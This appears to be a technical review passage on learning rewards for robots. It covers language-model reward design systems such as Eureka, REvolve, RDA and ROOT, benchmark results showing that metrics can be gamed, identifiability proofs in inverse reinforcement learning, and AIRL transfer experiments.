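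The Eureka paper compared Eureka's rewards with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. Eureka's rewards did at least as well on 24 of 29 tasks, so the often-quoted figure of 83% includes ties. The average improvement was 52%, where 100% is the gain from using the human-written reward instead of the bare task metric.

The human rewards had an advantage in the comparison because the training algorithm's settings had been tuned for them. Eureka also had an advantage, because Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times per task and selected each result from up to 400 candidates, using the same metric that decided the comparison. The result shows that a language model can search well when it has a score to optimise, but gives little evidence about whether the model understands what the designer wants.

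In one experiment with Eureka, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described in words what to improve, and Eureka revised the reward accordingly. The new policy ran a bit slower than the one with the best score, but a large majority of 20 people preferred it because its gait looked safer and more stable.

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe a system that writes a reward from a one-sentence instruction and revises it when a user watches the trained robot and comments on what to change. Even without comments, the rewards did about as well as or better than expert-written ones on 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks. Comments helped when the instruction was ambiguous. For example, a four-legged robot told to lie down ended up the wrong way round, and one comment about which way its torso should face fixed this. The researchers wrote the comments themselves,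 so it is unclear how well the method works for other users.

### Who scores the policies?

Eureka needs a task metric before it can start. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *REvolve*, because a designer who could write a good measure of driving could probably write a good reward for it too. The objection is weak for a task like lifting a cube, where success is easy to test and the hard part is rewarding the steps that lead to it. It is much stronger for driving, where people recognise good behaviour but struggle to express it as a formula.

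REvolve uses human judgments to score rewards. In each round, ten volunteers each compared 20 pairs of short videos, and REvolve converted their choices into scores with the Elo system used for ranking chess players. REvolve also keeps many rewards and combines parts of them, whereas Eureka revises only the best one. A separate group later preferred REvolve's policies to Eureka's in simulated driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand.

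The REvolve team's own formula for good driving can give similar scores to drives of very different lengths. The team trained new policies with the finished rewards in a simulation with heavy traffic. REvolve's policy scored 0.68 and a human driver scored 0.75, but the policy's episodes ended after 135 steps on average, while the human drove for all 1,000.

A metric that works in simulation can also be misleading on a real robot. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DrEureka* that a simulated robot can often score higher by overworking its motors, so the search favours rewards that leave out safety terms. They tested the policy from plain Eureka on a real four-legged robot that was supposed to walk at 2 metres per second, and the robot didn't move forward at all.

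Ma and colleagues then added an instruction to the prompt asking for safe, smooth motion. They also varied friction, weight and other physical properties during training, a technique called domain randomisation. The resulting policies averaged 1.66 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for a human-designed setup. With the new reward but no randomisation, the robot reached 1.21, so most of the improvement over plain Eureka came from the reward. But adding the instruction required someone to know that the metric left out safety.

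The other option is to replace the metric with a model that evaluates videos. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, RDA, which uses a vision-language model that takes in images as well as text. The model splits the instruction into subtasks, then uses videos of each trained policy to score every subtask from 0 to 1, with a written reason for each score. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score and uses the reasons to revise it.

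In one task, a humanoid has to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while staying in contact with it. Eureka's policy threw the package. An early RDA policy leaned on it with its torso, and according to the video model, the hands were barely touching it. The next version of the reward multiplied the points for pushing by a measure of how well both hands touched the package. The rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, although the package had been reaching the target since early in the search.

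Across four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 on this rating and Eureka averaged 0.47, but Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. GPT-4.1 assigned the ratings, and the search used GPT-5. Both models judged the same kind of video, so the same behaviour could easily fool both.

### Comparing methods on equal terms

These papers used different language models, tasks and amounts of training, so their numbers can't settle which method is best. The BIRD team rebuilt 14 methods in one program and compared six of them: Eureka, REvolve, RDA, RF-Agent, R* and CARD. They used 21 tasks from four collections:

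- Meta-World has a robot arm do simple jobs such as opening a drawer.
- The MuJoCo tasks involve simple bodies, such as a one-legged hopper.
- Assistax simulates care work, such as feeding a patient.
- HumanoidBench has a humanoid walk and crawl.

Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search except CARD trained 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds. CARD trains only one policy per round, so it used about a tenth as much training. An automatic score replaced REvolve's human judges.

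REvolve did best on every collection except HumanoidBench, where RDA was ahead. No other method consistently beat another by more than the margin of error. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums and revisions mainly adjust the weights. In a separate test, Eureka wrote 16 candidate rewards per task, either all at once or over several rounds. The choice made little difference on seven of ten Meta-World tasks. On three harder tasks, writing all 16 at once did worst, so feedback helps when the first attempts fail.

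The search did not work by rediscovering the reference reward. The team measured the distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward, using a metric unaffected by potential-based shaping. On Meta-World, the distance fell clearly over five rounds in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and it rose in 10. Rewards closer to the reference didn't train better policies.

The team then tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA or CARD across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

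- testing each policy at the point in training when it earned the most from its own reward, instead of at the end
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking candidates by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work

Giving the language model tips on writing rewards or the simulator's source code had no clear benefit, and neither did keeping a larger pool of candidates. With 30 tests, one of the four clear effects could be due to chance, and nine tasks may be too few to reveal small effects. But many of the ideas had looked helpful in the papers that introduced them, so a gain measured within one method on its own tasks is weak evidence that the idea works elsewhere.

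The team started from RDA and tried 24 variations on four Meta-World tasks. The last one, ERA-U, makes five changes to RDA, including the rule about when to test a policy, a written plan before the reward code, and simulator data for the video judge. A second version, ERA-S, differs only in ranking candidates by the benchmark's own signal instead of the judge's rating.

In the overall ranking, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, even when the team left out the tasks used for development. ERA-S clearly beat REvolve, and ERA-U clearly beat RDA. Access to the benchmark's signal therefore helps, but even without it, ERA-U ranked above Eureka, RF-Agent, R* and CARD.

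### Do high scores mean good behaviour?

Two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did the task the way they expected). The table compares completion ratings with benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings and the scores rank the clips in the same order.

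| Collection | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The correlations are low on Assistax and HumanoidBench for opposite reasons. On Assistax, the raters gave higher scores than the benchmark did. They saw the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but often couldn't tell from the video whether the tool was touching the right spot. The benchmark measures contact directly, so its scores are probably more accurate here.

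On HumanoidBench, nine of the 67 clips earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. The humanoids flailed instead of walking or crawling. To check whether this was only a result of the training, the team wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies, so the problem is in the reference reward.

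Assistax's reference reward includes terms for contact force, but it still gave a high score to the scratching policy that pressed on a patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax measure of what patients would prefer. A video judge might well have missed the force, which is hard to see.

The exact numbers are uncertain because they come from only two raters, who knew the purpose of the study. The 95% interval for the Assistax correlation runs from 0 to 0.76, and the HumanoidBench figure comes from only two tasks. The raters also agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). The conclusion about HumanoidBench is more reliable than these figures suggest, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings there were the lowest possible and the raters were highly confident in all of them.

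The team also used these clips to test the video judge. For poor policies, its ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as people's ratings were. For high-scoring policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people's. A search guided by such a judge may stop improving once its policies get good. The judge had also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the result, which the team discovered only when people watched the videos.

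### Rewards for a requested style

If natural movement matters, the designer can make it part of the task. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) asked for particular styles of movement, such as a four-legged robot trotting or crawling sideways like a crab. ROOT stores every reward it tries in a tree, along with the policy trained on it and a video model's comments. If a revision makes the behaviour worse, ROOT can go back to an earlier version and try something else.

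The researchers compared ROOT with five other methods on seven simulated tasks. Three video models not used in the search rated the results, and ROOT averaged 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for the best competitor. People compared videos for three of the behaviours and preferred ROOT to the other methods in 51% to 63% of choices, excluding ties, so the low end is barely above the 50% expected by chance.

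The video ratings can be badly wrong about movement. Language to Rewards, an older method in which the language model fills in a fixed template, was the best-rated competitor and got 4.61 out of 5 for trotting. But Sadikoglu and colleagues also measured each gait from simulator data, and its trot scored 9.8% on their combined measure of survival, speed, leg coordination and smoothness. Another method, LAPP, was rated 3.94 for a trot that scored zero on the same measure. The researchers warn that video ratings can't establish whether the legs move correctly.

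The simulator measures are also incomplete. For the crab walk, the researchers counted how often the correct feet touched the ground together. Text2Reward scored 65% and ROOT 48%, but the video models strongly preferred ROOT, as did the human raters when they compared it with all the competitors combined. Foot contacts don't measure posture, which also affects whether a gait looks like a crab walk.

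Removing ROOT's record of past attempts cut its average score on the simulator measures from 51% to 11% over three tasks, and removing the video feedback as well cut it to 2%. These drops are large, but the reported error margins cover only repeated runs of the finished policy, not repeats of the whole search, and one lucky or unlucky search can change the result substantially. The BIRD team, by contrast, ran five to ten searches for each method and task.

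ROOT's trotting policy also worked on a real robot without further training. It kept the diagonal leg pattern and had a steadier rhythm than the manufacturer's controller and a policy trained with a hand-written reward. Each of the three had seven or eight trials.

### What a benchmark that can be gamed can show

BIRD gives good evidence of which methods are better at finding rewards that raise its scores, because they all aimed to raise them with nearly the same training, apart from CARD. On Meta-World, where the human ratings follow the score closely, a higher rank also means that the arm does the task more often. On HumanoidBench, a higher rank may only mean that the method is better at exploiting the reference reward.

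In the humanoid walking task, a low score is more informative than a high one. A humanoid that walked upright at the target speed would earn a high reward, so a policy with a low score has not learned to walk properly. A policy with a high score might walk properly, but it might also hop backwards.

Flaws in the task metric matter more for automated search than for a person designing rewards by hand. A person who checks the metric occasionally and also watches the robot may notice that it is hopping backwards. A program that trains 40 policies and keeps the one with the highest score is optimising the metric, so it tends to find the metric's flaws just as a policy finds flaws in its reward. Language models can fix a badly written reward, but the specification failure can reappear in the metric or judge used to score the policies. A judge that scores policies from video, for example, can miss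 failures that the camera doesn't show or that the judge can't recognise.

Before starting a search, a designer can quickly write a few policies that obviously do the wrong thing, like the two hand-written ones, and check that the metric gives them low scores. This can't prove that a metric is safe, but it would have exposed the flaw in HumanoidBench's reference reward before anyone trained a policy.

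## Proofs about what demonstrations can reveal of a reward

### Two explanations for one choice

Every set of demonstrations fits many rewards, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out that some differences between the fitting rewards never matter, such as doubling every reward value. Other differences change what the robot does, though perhaps only in states the demonstrator never visited.

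Suppose a robot starts in state S, between two doors. The left door leads to a goal G, where the robot stays and earns 1 point per step forever. The right door leads to a dead end D, where it stays and earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, arriving in G is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The robot arrives one step after choosing the door, so going left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, going right is worth 0, and the demonstrator goes left.

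The obvious explanation is that G is a good place to be. But the demonstrator would behave in the same way if both rooms were worthless and going right cost 9 points:

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Going left from S | 0 | 0 |
| Going right from S | 0 | −9 |
| Each step in G | 1 | 0 |
| Each step in D | 0 | 0 |
| Total for going left | 9 | 0 |
| Total for going right | 0 | −9 |

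Going left earns 9 points more than going right under either reward, so no number of demonstrations with these doors can distinguish the two rewards. The second reward is the first plus potential-based shaping. Each state's potential is the most reward the robot can still collect from that state under the first reward, which is 9 for S, 10 for G and 0 for D.

If the doors are swapped so that left leads to the dead end, a policy trained on the shaped reward still goes left, because going right still loses 9 points. A policy trained on a reward that depends only on the state, with 1 for G and 0 elsewhere, goes right and reaches the goal. The shaped reward is a realistic mistake, because Fu and colleagues showed that the simplest form of adversarial reward learning, if it trains perfectly, learns almost exactly the shaped reward's numbers.

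### A demonstrator who makes mistakes

People sometimes choose the wrong door, and a model that allows only perfect choices would break down at the first mistake. Most of the proofs therefore use the maximum-entropy model, in which the demonstrator tries to collect reward but also gets a bonus for keeping their choices random. Under this model, better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b))

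The sum runs over all actions b available in state s. Q(s, a) is the value of an action, which combines its immediate reward with the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · average of V(s′)

V(s′) is the total that the demonstrator can expect from the next state onwards, including the bonuses. The first formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with actions in place of clips. In the door example, Q is 9 for left and 0 for right, so the demonstrator goes right about once in 8,100 attempts. If G gave only 0.1 points per step, the difference would shrink to 0.9 and the demonstrator would go right 29% of the time.

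Economists use the same model for decisions such as when to replace a bus engine. In their version, the person always picks the best action, but each action's value includes a random amount that the researcher can't see. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two versions predict the same behaviour if the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution.

Under this model, two rewards produce the same choice probabilities in every state exactly when they differ by potential-based shaping, a result that Kang traces to a 2002 economics paper by Magnac and Thesmar. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) describes the ambiguity in the reward as one free number per state. Someone could pick any value for each state and still find a reward that explains the behaviour. The door example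 has three free numbers, and a grid with 100 squares has 100.

This ambiguity remains even when the researcher knows the demonstrator's exact probabilities. A limited number of demonstrations adds more. Fifty attempts at the doors would almost certainly all go left, but they would also all go left if G gave 2 points per step, or 100. To use the model, the researcher must also know how random the demonstrator's choices are, because a careful demonstrator who slightly prefers G can make the same choices as a careless one who strongly prefers it.

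### Rewards that survive a change of dynamics

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled if it yields the same best policy as the true reward under every dynamics considered. If r is the true reward, r′ the learned one and 𝒯 a collection of dynamics, this means

π*(r′, T) = π*(r, T) for every T in 𝒯

where π*(r, T) is the best policy for reward r under dynamics T. The shaped reward in the door example isn't disentangled if 𝒯 includes both arrangements of the doors. Fu and colleagues proved two theorems about transfer to all possible dynamics, both for true rewards that depend only on the state.

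By the first theorem, a learned reward that also depends only on the state will transfer to all dynamics if every pair of states in the original environment is linked. Two states are linked if the robot can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

The proof is short when every action has a certain outcome. Since both rewards explain the same behaviour, they differ by a shaping term:

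r′(s) − r(s) = γf(s′) − f(s)

where f is some potential. The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the right side can't either. This means that f(s′) has to be the same wherever the robot goes from s, and any two states that it can reach from s must have the same potential. Following the links spreads this equality to every state. The potential is then a constant, and the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant. (As with rewards learned from comparisons, the constant matters only if episodes can end early.)

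In the door example, G and D are linked through S, so any state-only reward that explains the demonstrator's probabilities must be exactly 1 point per step higher in G than in D. No action leads to S, so S is not linked to either room and its reward stays undetermined. This does no harm as long as the robot never returns to S. A third action, waiting at S, would link all three states.

If a robot on a chessboard has to move one square up, down, left or right at every step, it always alternates between white and black squares, so no white square has a link to a black one. With γ = 0.9, the learned reward could then include a spurious 0.9 on white squares and −1 on black ones. The demonstrations can't rule this out, because a bonus of 0.9 now and a discounted penalty of 0.9 × 1 on the next step cancel out. But in a new environment where the robot can stand still, it could stop on a white square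 and collect the bonus forever.

The second theorem is that a reward can transfer to all dynamics only if it depends on the state alone. Fu and colleagues proved it with a case much like the swapped doors. A robot goes back and forth between a state S and one of two rooms, earning 1 point for each return from room A and losing 1 for each return from room B. Giving these points when the robot leaves S, instead of when it returns, doesn't change the best policy. But if someone then swaps which room each action leads to, a policy trained on the altered reward visits room B over and over.

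Transfer to all dynamics is a demanding standard because it includes worlds where the command to move left moves the robot right. A worn gripper or a heavier load changes the dynamics much less, and a reward that depends on actions may still work well enough in those cases.

### What the proofs assume

The theorems don't help much if the true reward depends on actions. A state-only reward can't express such a task, and the second theorem no longer holds, because the true reward itself transfers everywhere despite depending on actions. Many robot tasks have rewards of this kind, since designers often want smooth commands and low motor effort. Eureka's four-legged robot showed what can happen when a reward leaves these out.

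Fu and colleagues' own algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), learns a state-only reward and a shaping term together. They proved that the state-only reward recovers the true reward, up to an added constant. Kang lists four conditions for this proof: the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, the demonstrations cover a fully linked set of states, and training reaches its exact optimum. If any of these fails, the ambiguity can return.

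Determinism matters because the linking condition isn't enough when outcomes are random, even for the first theorem. Suppose that from S one action leads to G or D with equal probability, while another always leads to a third room, X. All three rooms count as linked, since the robot can reach each of them from S in one step. But the demonstrator's choices show only how X compares with the average of G and D, not which of G and D is better. As Kang explains, the dynamics have to be varied enough that only a constant potential has the same average after every action.

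AIRL has a further problem when an action's outcome is random. Its learned score depends on the state the robot ends up in, but the action probabilities that the score should match do not, so an exact match may be impossible.

Reaching the optimum exactly is also hard, because the policy must match the demonstrator so closely that even the best discriminator can tell them apart no better than chance. Before that point, the learned score partly reflects the current policy's flaws.

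Economists usually fix the reward of one action in every state instead. In the bus example, the researcher knows what a new engine costs. The fixed reward, the dynamics and the choice probabilities together determine all the other rewards, even if outcomes are random and rewards depend on actions. For a robot, someone would have to know the true reward of, say, doing nothing in every state. A wrong guess would still lead to a reward function that explains the demonstrations, but that function could fail under new dynamics.

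### The rank test and random matrices

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the linking condition with a test on a matrix. Let N be the number of states, and let P contain the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the demonstrator's policy. Let I be the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The test is

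rank(P − I) = N − 1

where the rank is the number of independent rows. To show that linking isn't enough, they give an example with three states. From the middle state the robot moves to each of the three with probability 1/3, and it never leaves either of the outer two. All three states have links, but the rank is 1 instead of 2.

However, P alone does not determine whether the reward can be recovered, because it averages over the demonstrator's actions and so omits the effect of each one. The same three-state matrix can arise in two ways. In one, the robot has no control and moves by chance, so the demonstrations reveal nothing about the reward. In the other, the robot has three reliable actions in the middle state (left, wait and right), but no action has any effect in the outer two. If the demonstrator uses the three actions equally often, the model implies that all three states have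 the same reward.

The test can also pass when it should fail. For example, if a robot travels around a ring of states with only one action available, the rank is N − 1, but every reward fits the robot's behaviour because it never makes a choice. The proof goes wrong because it sets the error in the learned reward to zero in the step that should show that the error is constant.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present the same rank condition as both necessary and sufficient, and argue that large environments nearly always meet it. Since P is usually unknown, they treat it as random, drawing each row from a flat prior in which every way of dividing the probability among the N states is equally likely. They prove that one singular value of P − I is then exactly zero, and that the others approach 1 as N grows. A second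 singular value near zero would mean that the matrix was close to losing more rank, so values near 1 suggest that it is not. Their simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree with this.

The prior does not resemble a robot, though, because it allows a jump from any state to any other in a single step, while a real arm moves only a short distance between commands. On a 30 × 30 grid with moves to neighbouring squares, each row of P has at most four nonzero entries out of 900. If the robot moves at random on this grid, the smallest nonzero singular value is about 0.003, far from 1. The proof allows zeros that represent obstacles, but only in a few rows, and a robot's matrix has zeros in every row. In the paper's maze simulations, the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers got wider. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect that a robot's environment will pass, and passing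 wouldn't guarantee that the reward transfers.

A sounder test compares the actions with one another. It takes the transition matrix for each action, T₁, T₂ and so on, and stacks the differences T₁ − T₂, T₁ − T₃ and so on into one tall matrix. Rolland and colleagues, building on earlier work by Cao and colleagues, explain that demonstrations in one environment determine a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank N − 1. The ring fails this test because it has no second action to compare, while the state with the actions left, wait and right passes.

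Rolland and colleagues also tried the test on a grid of 100 squares in which the agent sometimes steps to a random neighbouring square instead of making its chosen move. The grid passed, so sparse transitions alone don't make an environment fail. But a robotics lab would need to estimate the dynamics of its own environment before running the test, and small errors in those estimates can change the rank.

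### Demonstrations under several dynamics

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to watch the demonstrator again after the doors have changed places. Let x be how much more the robot earns immediately for going left than for going right, and let g be how much more G pays per step than D. Before the swap, the demonstrator's choices put left ahead by 9 points:

x + 9g = 9

After the swap, right is ahead by 9:

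x − 9g = −9

The only solution is x = 0 and g = 1, so the preference comes entirely from the rooms. This calculation did not require the reward to depend on states alone.

Rolland and colleagues give a general version. Each demonstrator leaves N free numbers, where N is the number of states, so two demonstrators in different environments leave 2N. Both sets of numbers have to describe the same reward, which gives one equation for every combination of state and action. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2N − 1. The team generated 100 random examples with 18 states and five actions, and all of them had the required rank of 35. Random matrices are an easy case here too, but the 100-square grid also met the condition, with 20% of moves made at random in one version and 40% in the other. Two demonstrators in the same environment can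 also be enough if one of them discounts the future more heavily.

Some parts of a reward stay hidden no matter how many environments the demonstrator works in. If the demonstrator can't affect something, such as the wind, their actions can't show whether they prefer a north wind to a south wind. Transfer can still succeed. In a windy grid with 400 states, demonstrations under four different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal policy for a new pattern, even though the reward remained ambiguous.

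### Environments that are barely different

A rank test gives only a pass or a fail, and it assumes that the researcher knows the demonstrators' policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that a pass can be misleading. Its example has two states, one of which gives a reward of 1 per step. The robot's actions have no effect in the first environment and a tiny effect in the second. This pair of environments passes the rank test however tiny the effect is. But the exact opposite of the true reward fits the demonstrations almost as well, and a policy trained on this opposite reward does badly in a third environment where actions matter more.

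They propose measuring the difference between environments as an angle. For each environment, the shaping terms that its demonstrations can't detect form a flat surface in the space of all rewards. The more the surfaces for two environments tilt away from each other, the less can stay hidden in both. The measure is the second principal angle, θ, because the first is always zero (no environment reveals the constant). Suppose both demonstrators' behaviour scores within ε̂ of the best possible total under the learned reward. Then a policy trained on that reward, under any dynamics at all, comes within

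ε = ε̂ / (c · sin²(θ/2))

of the best possible total under the true reward. The number c depends on the problem. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

The bound can be far too loose to use. With γ = 0.9, four actions, and rewards of at most 1 in a model whose randomness is also set to 1, two of the factors inside 1/c alone multiply to about 8 × 10¹⁵. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the result as a worst case. In their grid experiments, two demonstrators faced winds from different directions, and stronger winds made the two environments more different. Transfer improved as the angle grew. Each demonstrator provided between 1,000 and a million demonstrations, far more than a person could reasonably record with a robot arm.

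They also proved a result for a single demonstrator, which is closer to what many robotics labs need. A reward learned in one environment, which may depend on actions, transfers approximately to similar environments. The bound on the loss grows with sin² of the largest angle between the two environments. It covers only nearby dynamics, so it gives no guarantee for a change as drastic as swapping the doors.

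### Choosing where to demonstrate

Changing a robot's surroundings, for instance by putting a heavier object on the table, is often easier than collecting demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm to choose which environment the demonstrator should work in next.

The algorithm first goes through all the available environments in turn as a warm-up. It then estimates how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour in each environment would depend on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It requests the next demonstrations where this dependence is greatest, updates the reward and repeats the estimate.

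The measure of success is the worst loss of true reward across the available environments when a policy trains on the learned reward. Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, this loss shrinks roughly in proportion to

1 / (number of demonstrations)

if logarithmic factors are left out. Doubling the demonstrations therefore halves the bound. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee, halving the bound takes four times as many. The number of available environments affects only the length of the warm-up. For an environment outside the set, there may be an additional error that no amount of data removes, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

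The researchers tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes with three goals of different value. Choosing mazes actively reached the same accuracy with 20 demonstrations as going through them in turn did with 100. The version that achieved this had no warm-up, so the proof doesn't cover it. The version with a warm-up caught up with it after about 60 demonstrations.

The benefit of active choice depends on how much the environments differ. When ten environments all revealed the same things about the reward, it had no advantage. When some were similar and others unusual, it helped even in environments the algorithm had never seen. After 100 demonstrations, the worst loss over 1,000 new environments was 0.126 for active choice without the warm-up and 0.136 with it, compared with 0.196 for taking the environments in turn and 0.244 for learning in just one.

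The algorithm often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that the reachable squares were equally good. This inference works because the simulated demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model exactly. A person in an unsolvable maze might search systematically, or give up and stand still, and the algorithm could wrongly infer a preference from either behavior.

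The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the demonstrator is optimal in the maximum-entropy sense, and that the researcher knows how random the demonstrator's choices are. If the demonstrator departs from this model, the error bound grows in proportion to the departure. All the experiments used small simulated environments with a finite number of states (49 in the mazes), and none used human demonstrators. The method also has to compute a separate policy for every environment it learns from, which would take a lot of computation for a robot arm.

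### When the reward stays ambiguous

If a lab can't vary the dynamics enough, it can keep all the rewards that fit the demonstrations and choose one that limits the damage if another is correct. Villin and colleagues cite a paper that selects rewards this way. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2026) introduces Rob-ReL, a method with worst-case guarantees.

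As in inverse reward design, a robot that plans for the worst case can miss something valuable. Suppose the robot has seen only the original arrangement, now faces the swapped doors, and considers both explanations possible. Going left earns 0 points under either explanation. Going right earns 9 if G is a good place to be, but −9 if the right door carries a penalty. A robot that maximises its worst-case total goes left, into the dead end. It avoids a possible loss of 9 points but misses the goal. One demonstration with the doors swapped would have shown that it should go right.

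## Simulation experiments that change the robot or its surroundings

Researchers test whether a learned reward transfers by learning it in one simulated environment, changing the robot or its surroundings, and training a new policy on the same reward. Most of these experiments use adversarial reward learning, which developed from an older method that copies an expert's behaviour and produces a good policy but no usable reward.

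### Why a finished discriminator makes a bad reward

Ho and Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) in 2016. It trains two neural networks against each other. The discriminator takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from the expert's demonstrations and not from the current policy. The policy earns more reward when its behaviour gets a higher D. A common formula is

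reward = −log(1 − D)

which gives 2.3 when D is 0.9 and only 0.1 when D is 0.1. The two networks take turns to improve until the policy behaves like the expert.

At that point, any state and action are as likely to have come from the policy as from the expert, so the best possible discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything. Fu and colleagues point out that this makes the discriminator useless as a reward. Every step earns 0.69, whether the robot is running or lying on its back, so a new policy trained on this reward has nothing to learn, except perhaps to make the episode last longer.

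Real training stops short of this ideal, and the resulting reward can be worse than a flat one. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, trained GAIL on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and saved the discriminator every five rounds. To get examples of running at every level of skill, they also recorded another policy as it learned from the true reward. The early discriminators recognised bad running, but the final ones gave it more reward than good running.

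Luo and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. Late in training the policy runs well, so the discriminator is no longer trained on examples of bad running and loses the ability to recognise it. The finished discriminator is therefore least reliable at the start of a new policy's training, when that policy still runs badly.

### How AIRL keeps a reward

Fu and colleagues' method, AIRL, uses the same contest but gives the discriminator a special form:

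D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the known probability that the current policy chooses action a in state s, and f is the function the program has to learn. Suppose the expert turns left at a junction 90% of the time, and the policy now does too. D is then 0.5 for both directions, as in GAIL. But D is 0.5 only when exp(f) equals π, so f is log 0.9 = −0.11 for left and log 0.1 = −2.30 for right. f therefore still differs between the two actions, even though D does not.

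Training starts from a set of demonstrations and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Adjust f so that D separates these recordings from the demonstrations.
3. Calculate the policy's reward, log D − log(1 − D).
4. Improve the policy on this reward with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The reward in step 3 has a simpler form. Since 1 − D = π / (exp(f) + π), the denominators cancel, which leaves

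log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π(a|s)

If the policy in the example still turns left only half the time, its reward is −0.11 + 0.69 = 0.59 for turning left and −2.30 + 0.69 = −1.61 for turning right, so it learns to turn left more often. The 0.69 is the term −log π, which is larger for rarer actions and keeps the policy from always turning left. Once the policy turns left 90% of the time, the reward is zero for both directions and the policy stops changing. This term works like the bonus for random choices in the maximum-entropy model of a demonstrator.

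The remaining problem is that f has become the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, so it is still tied to the original environment. To separate the goal from the way to reach it, Fu and colleagues split f into two learned functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the reward that they keep for later use, and h is the potential in a shaping term. The example of the robot with two doors (goal G on the left, dead end D on the right, γ = 0.9) shows what each of them absorbs. An expert who almost always goes left has an f of about 0 for left and −9 for right. The split can produce these numbers with g equal to 1 in G and 0 elsewhere, and h equal to the reward still obtainable from each state, which is 9 at the start, 10 in G and 0 in D:

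left: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0

right: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9

h encodes that the right door was a bad choice in this environment, and g encodes only the value of being in G. If the doors change places, a new policy trained with g still reaches the goal.

This works only if g can't depend on the action. Otherwise g could learn a penalty of 9 for going right while h stayed at zero, which would fit the demonstrations just as well. Fu and colleagues tested g with and without this restriction, so their experiments show how much it matters.

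### A moved wall and a damaged ant

The first experiments used small random worlds with 16 states and four actions, where only one state gave a reward. The version of the method whose learned reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward up to a constant. When the actions were changed to lead to different states, a policy trained on this reward was optimal. The version whose reward could also depend on actions learned a shaped reward, and a policy trained on that reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

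The next test was a maze in which a simulated ball had to reach a goal behind a wall. The way round the wall was on the left during the demonstrations and on the right afterwards. Only the reward learned by state-only AIRL consistently led the ball to the goal. The action-dependent reward favoured the old route, which the wall now blocked. The policy GAIL had learned in the original maze also favoured the old route, and it scored −29.9 in the new maze. For comparison, Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later trained policies on the true reward in both mazes and reached about −7.4.

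The hardest test changed the robot's body. The demonstrator was a four-legged "ant" that ran forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank two of its front legs and disabled them. According to Arnob, the motors in the disabled joints were about 150 times weaker than the others. The average scores over five runs were:

| How the damaged ant got its policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
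| Trained on the state-only AIRL reward | 130.3 |
| Trained on the state-only reward from an older adversarial method | −43.4 |
| Copied from GAIL's policy for the healthy ant | −58.8 |

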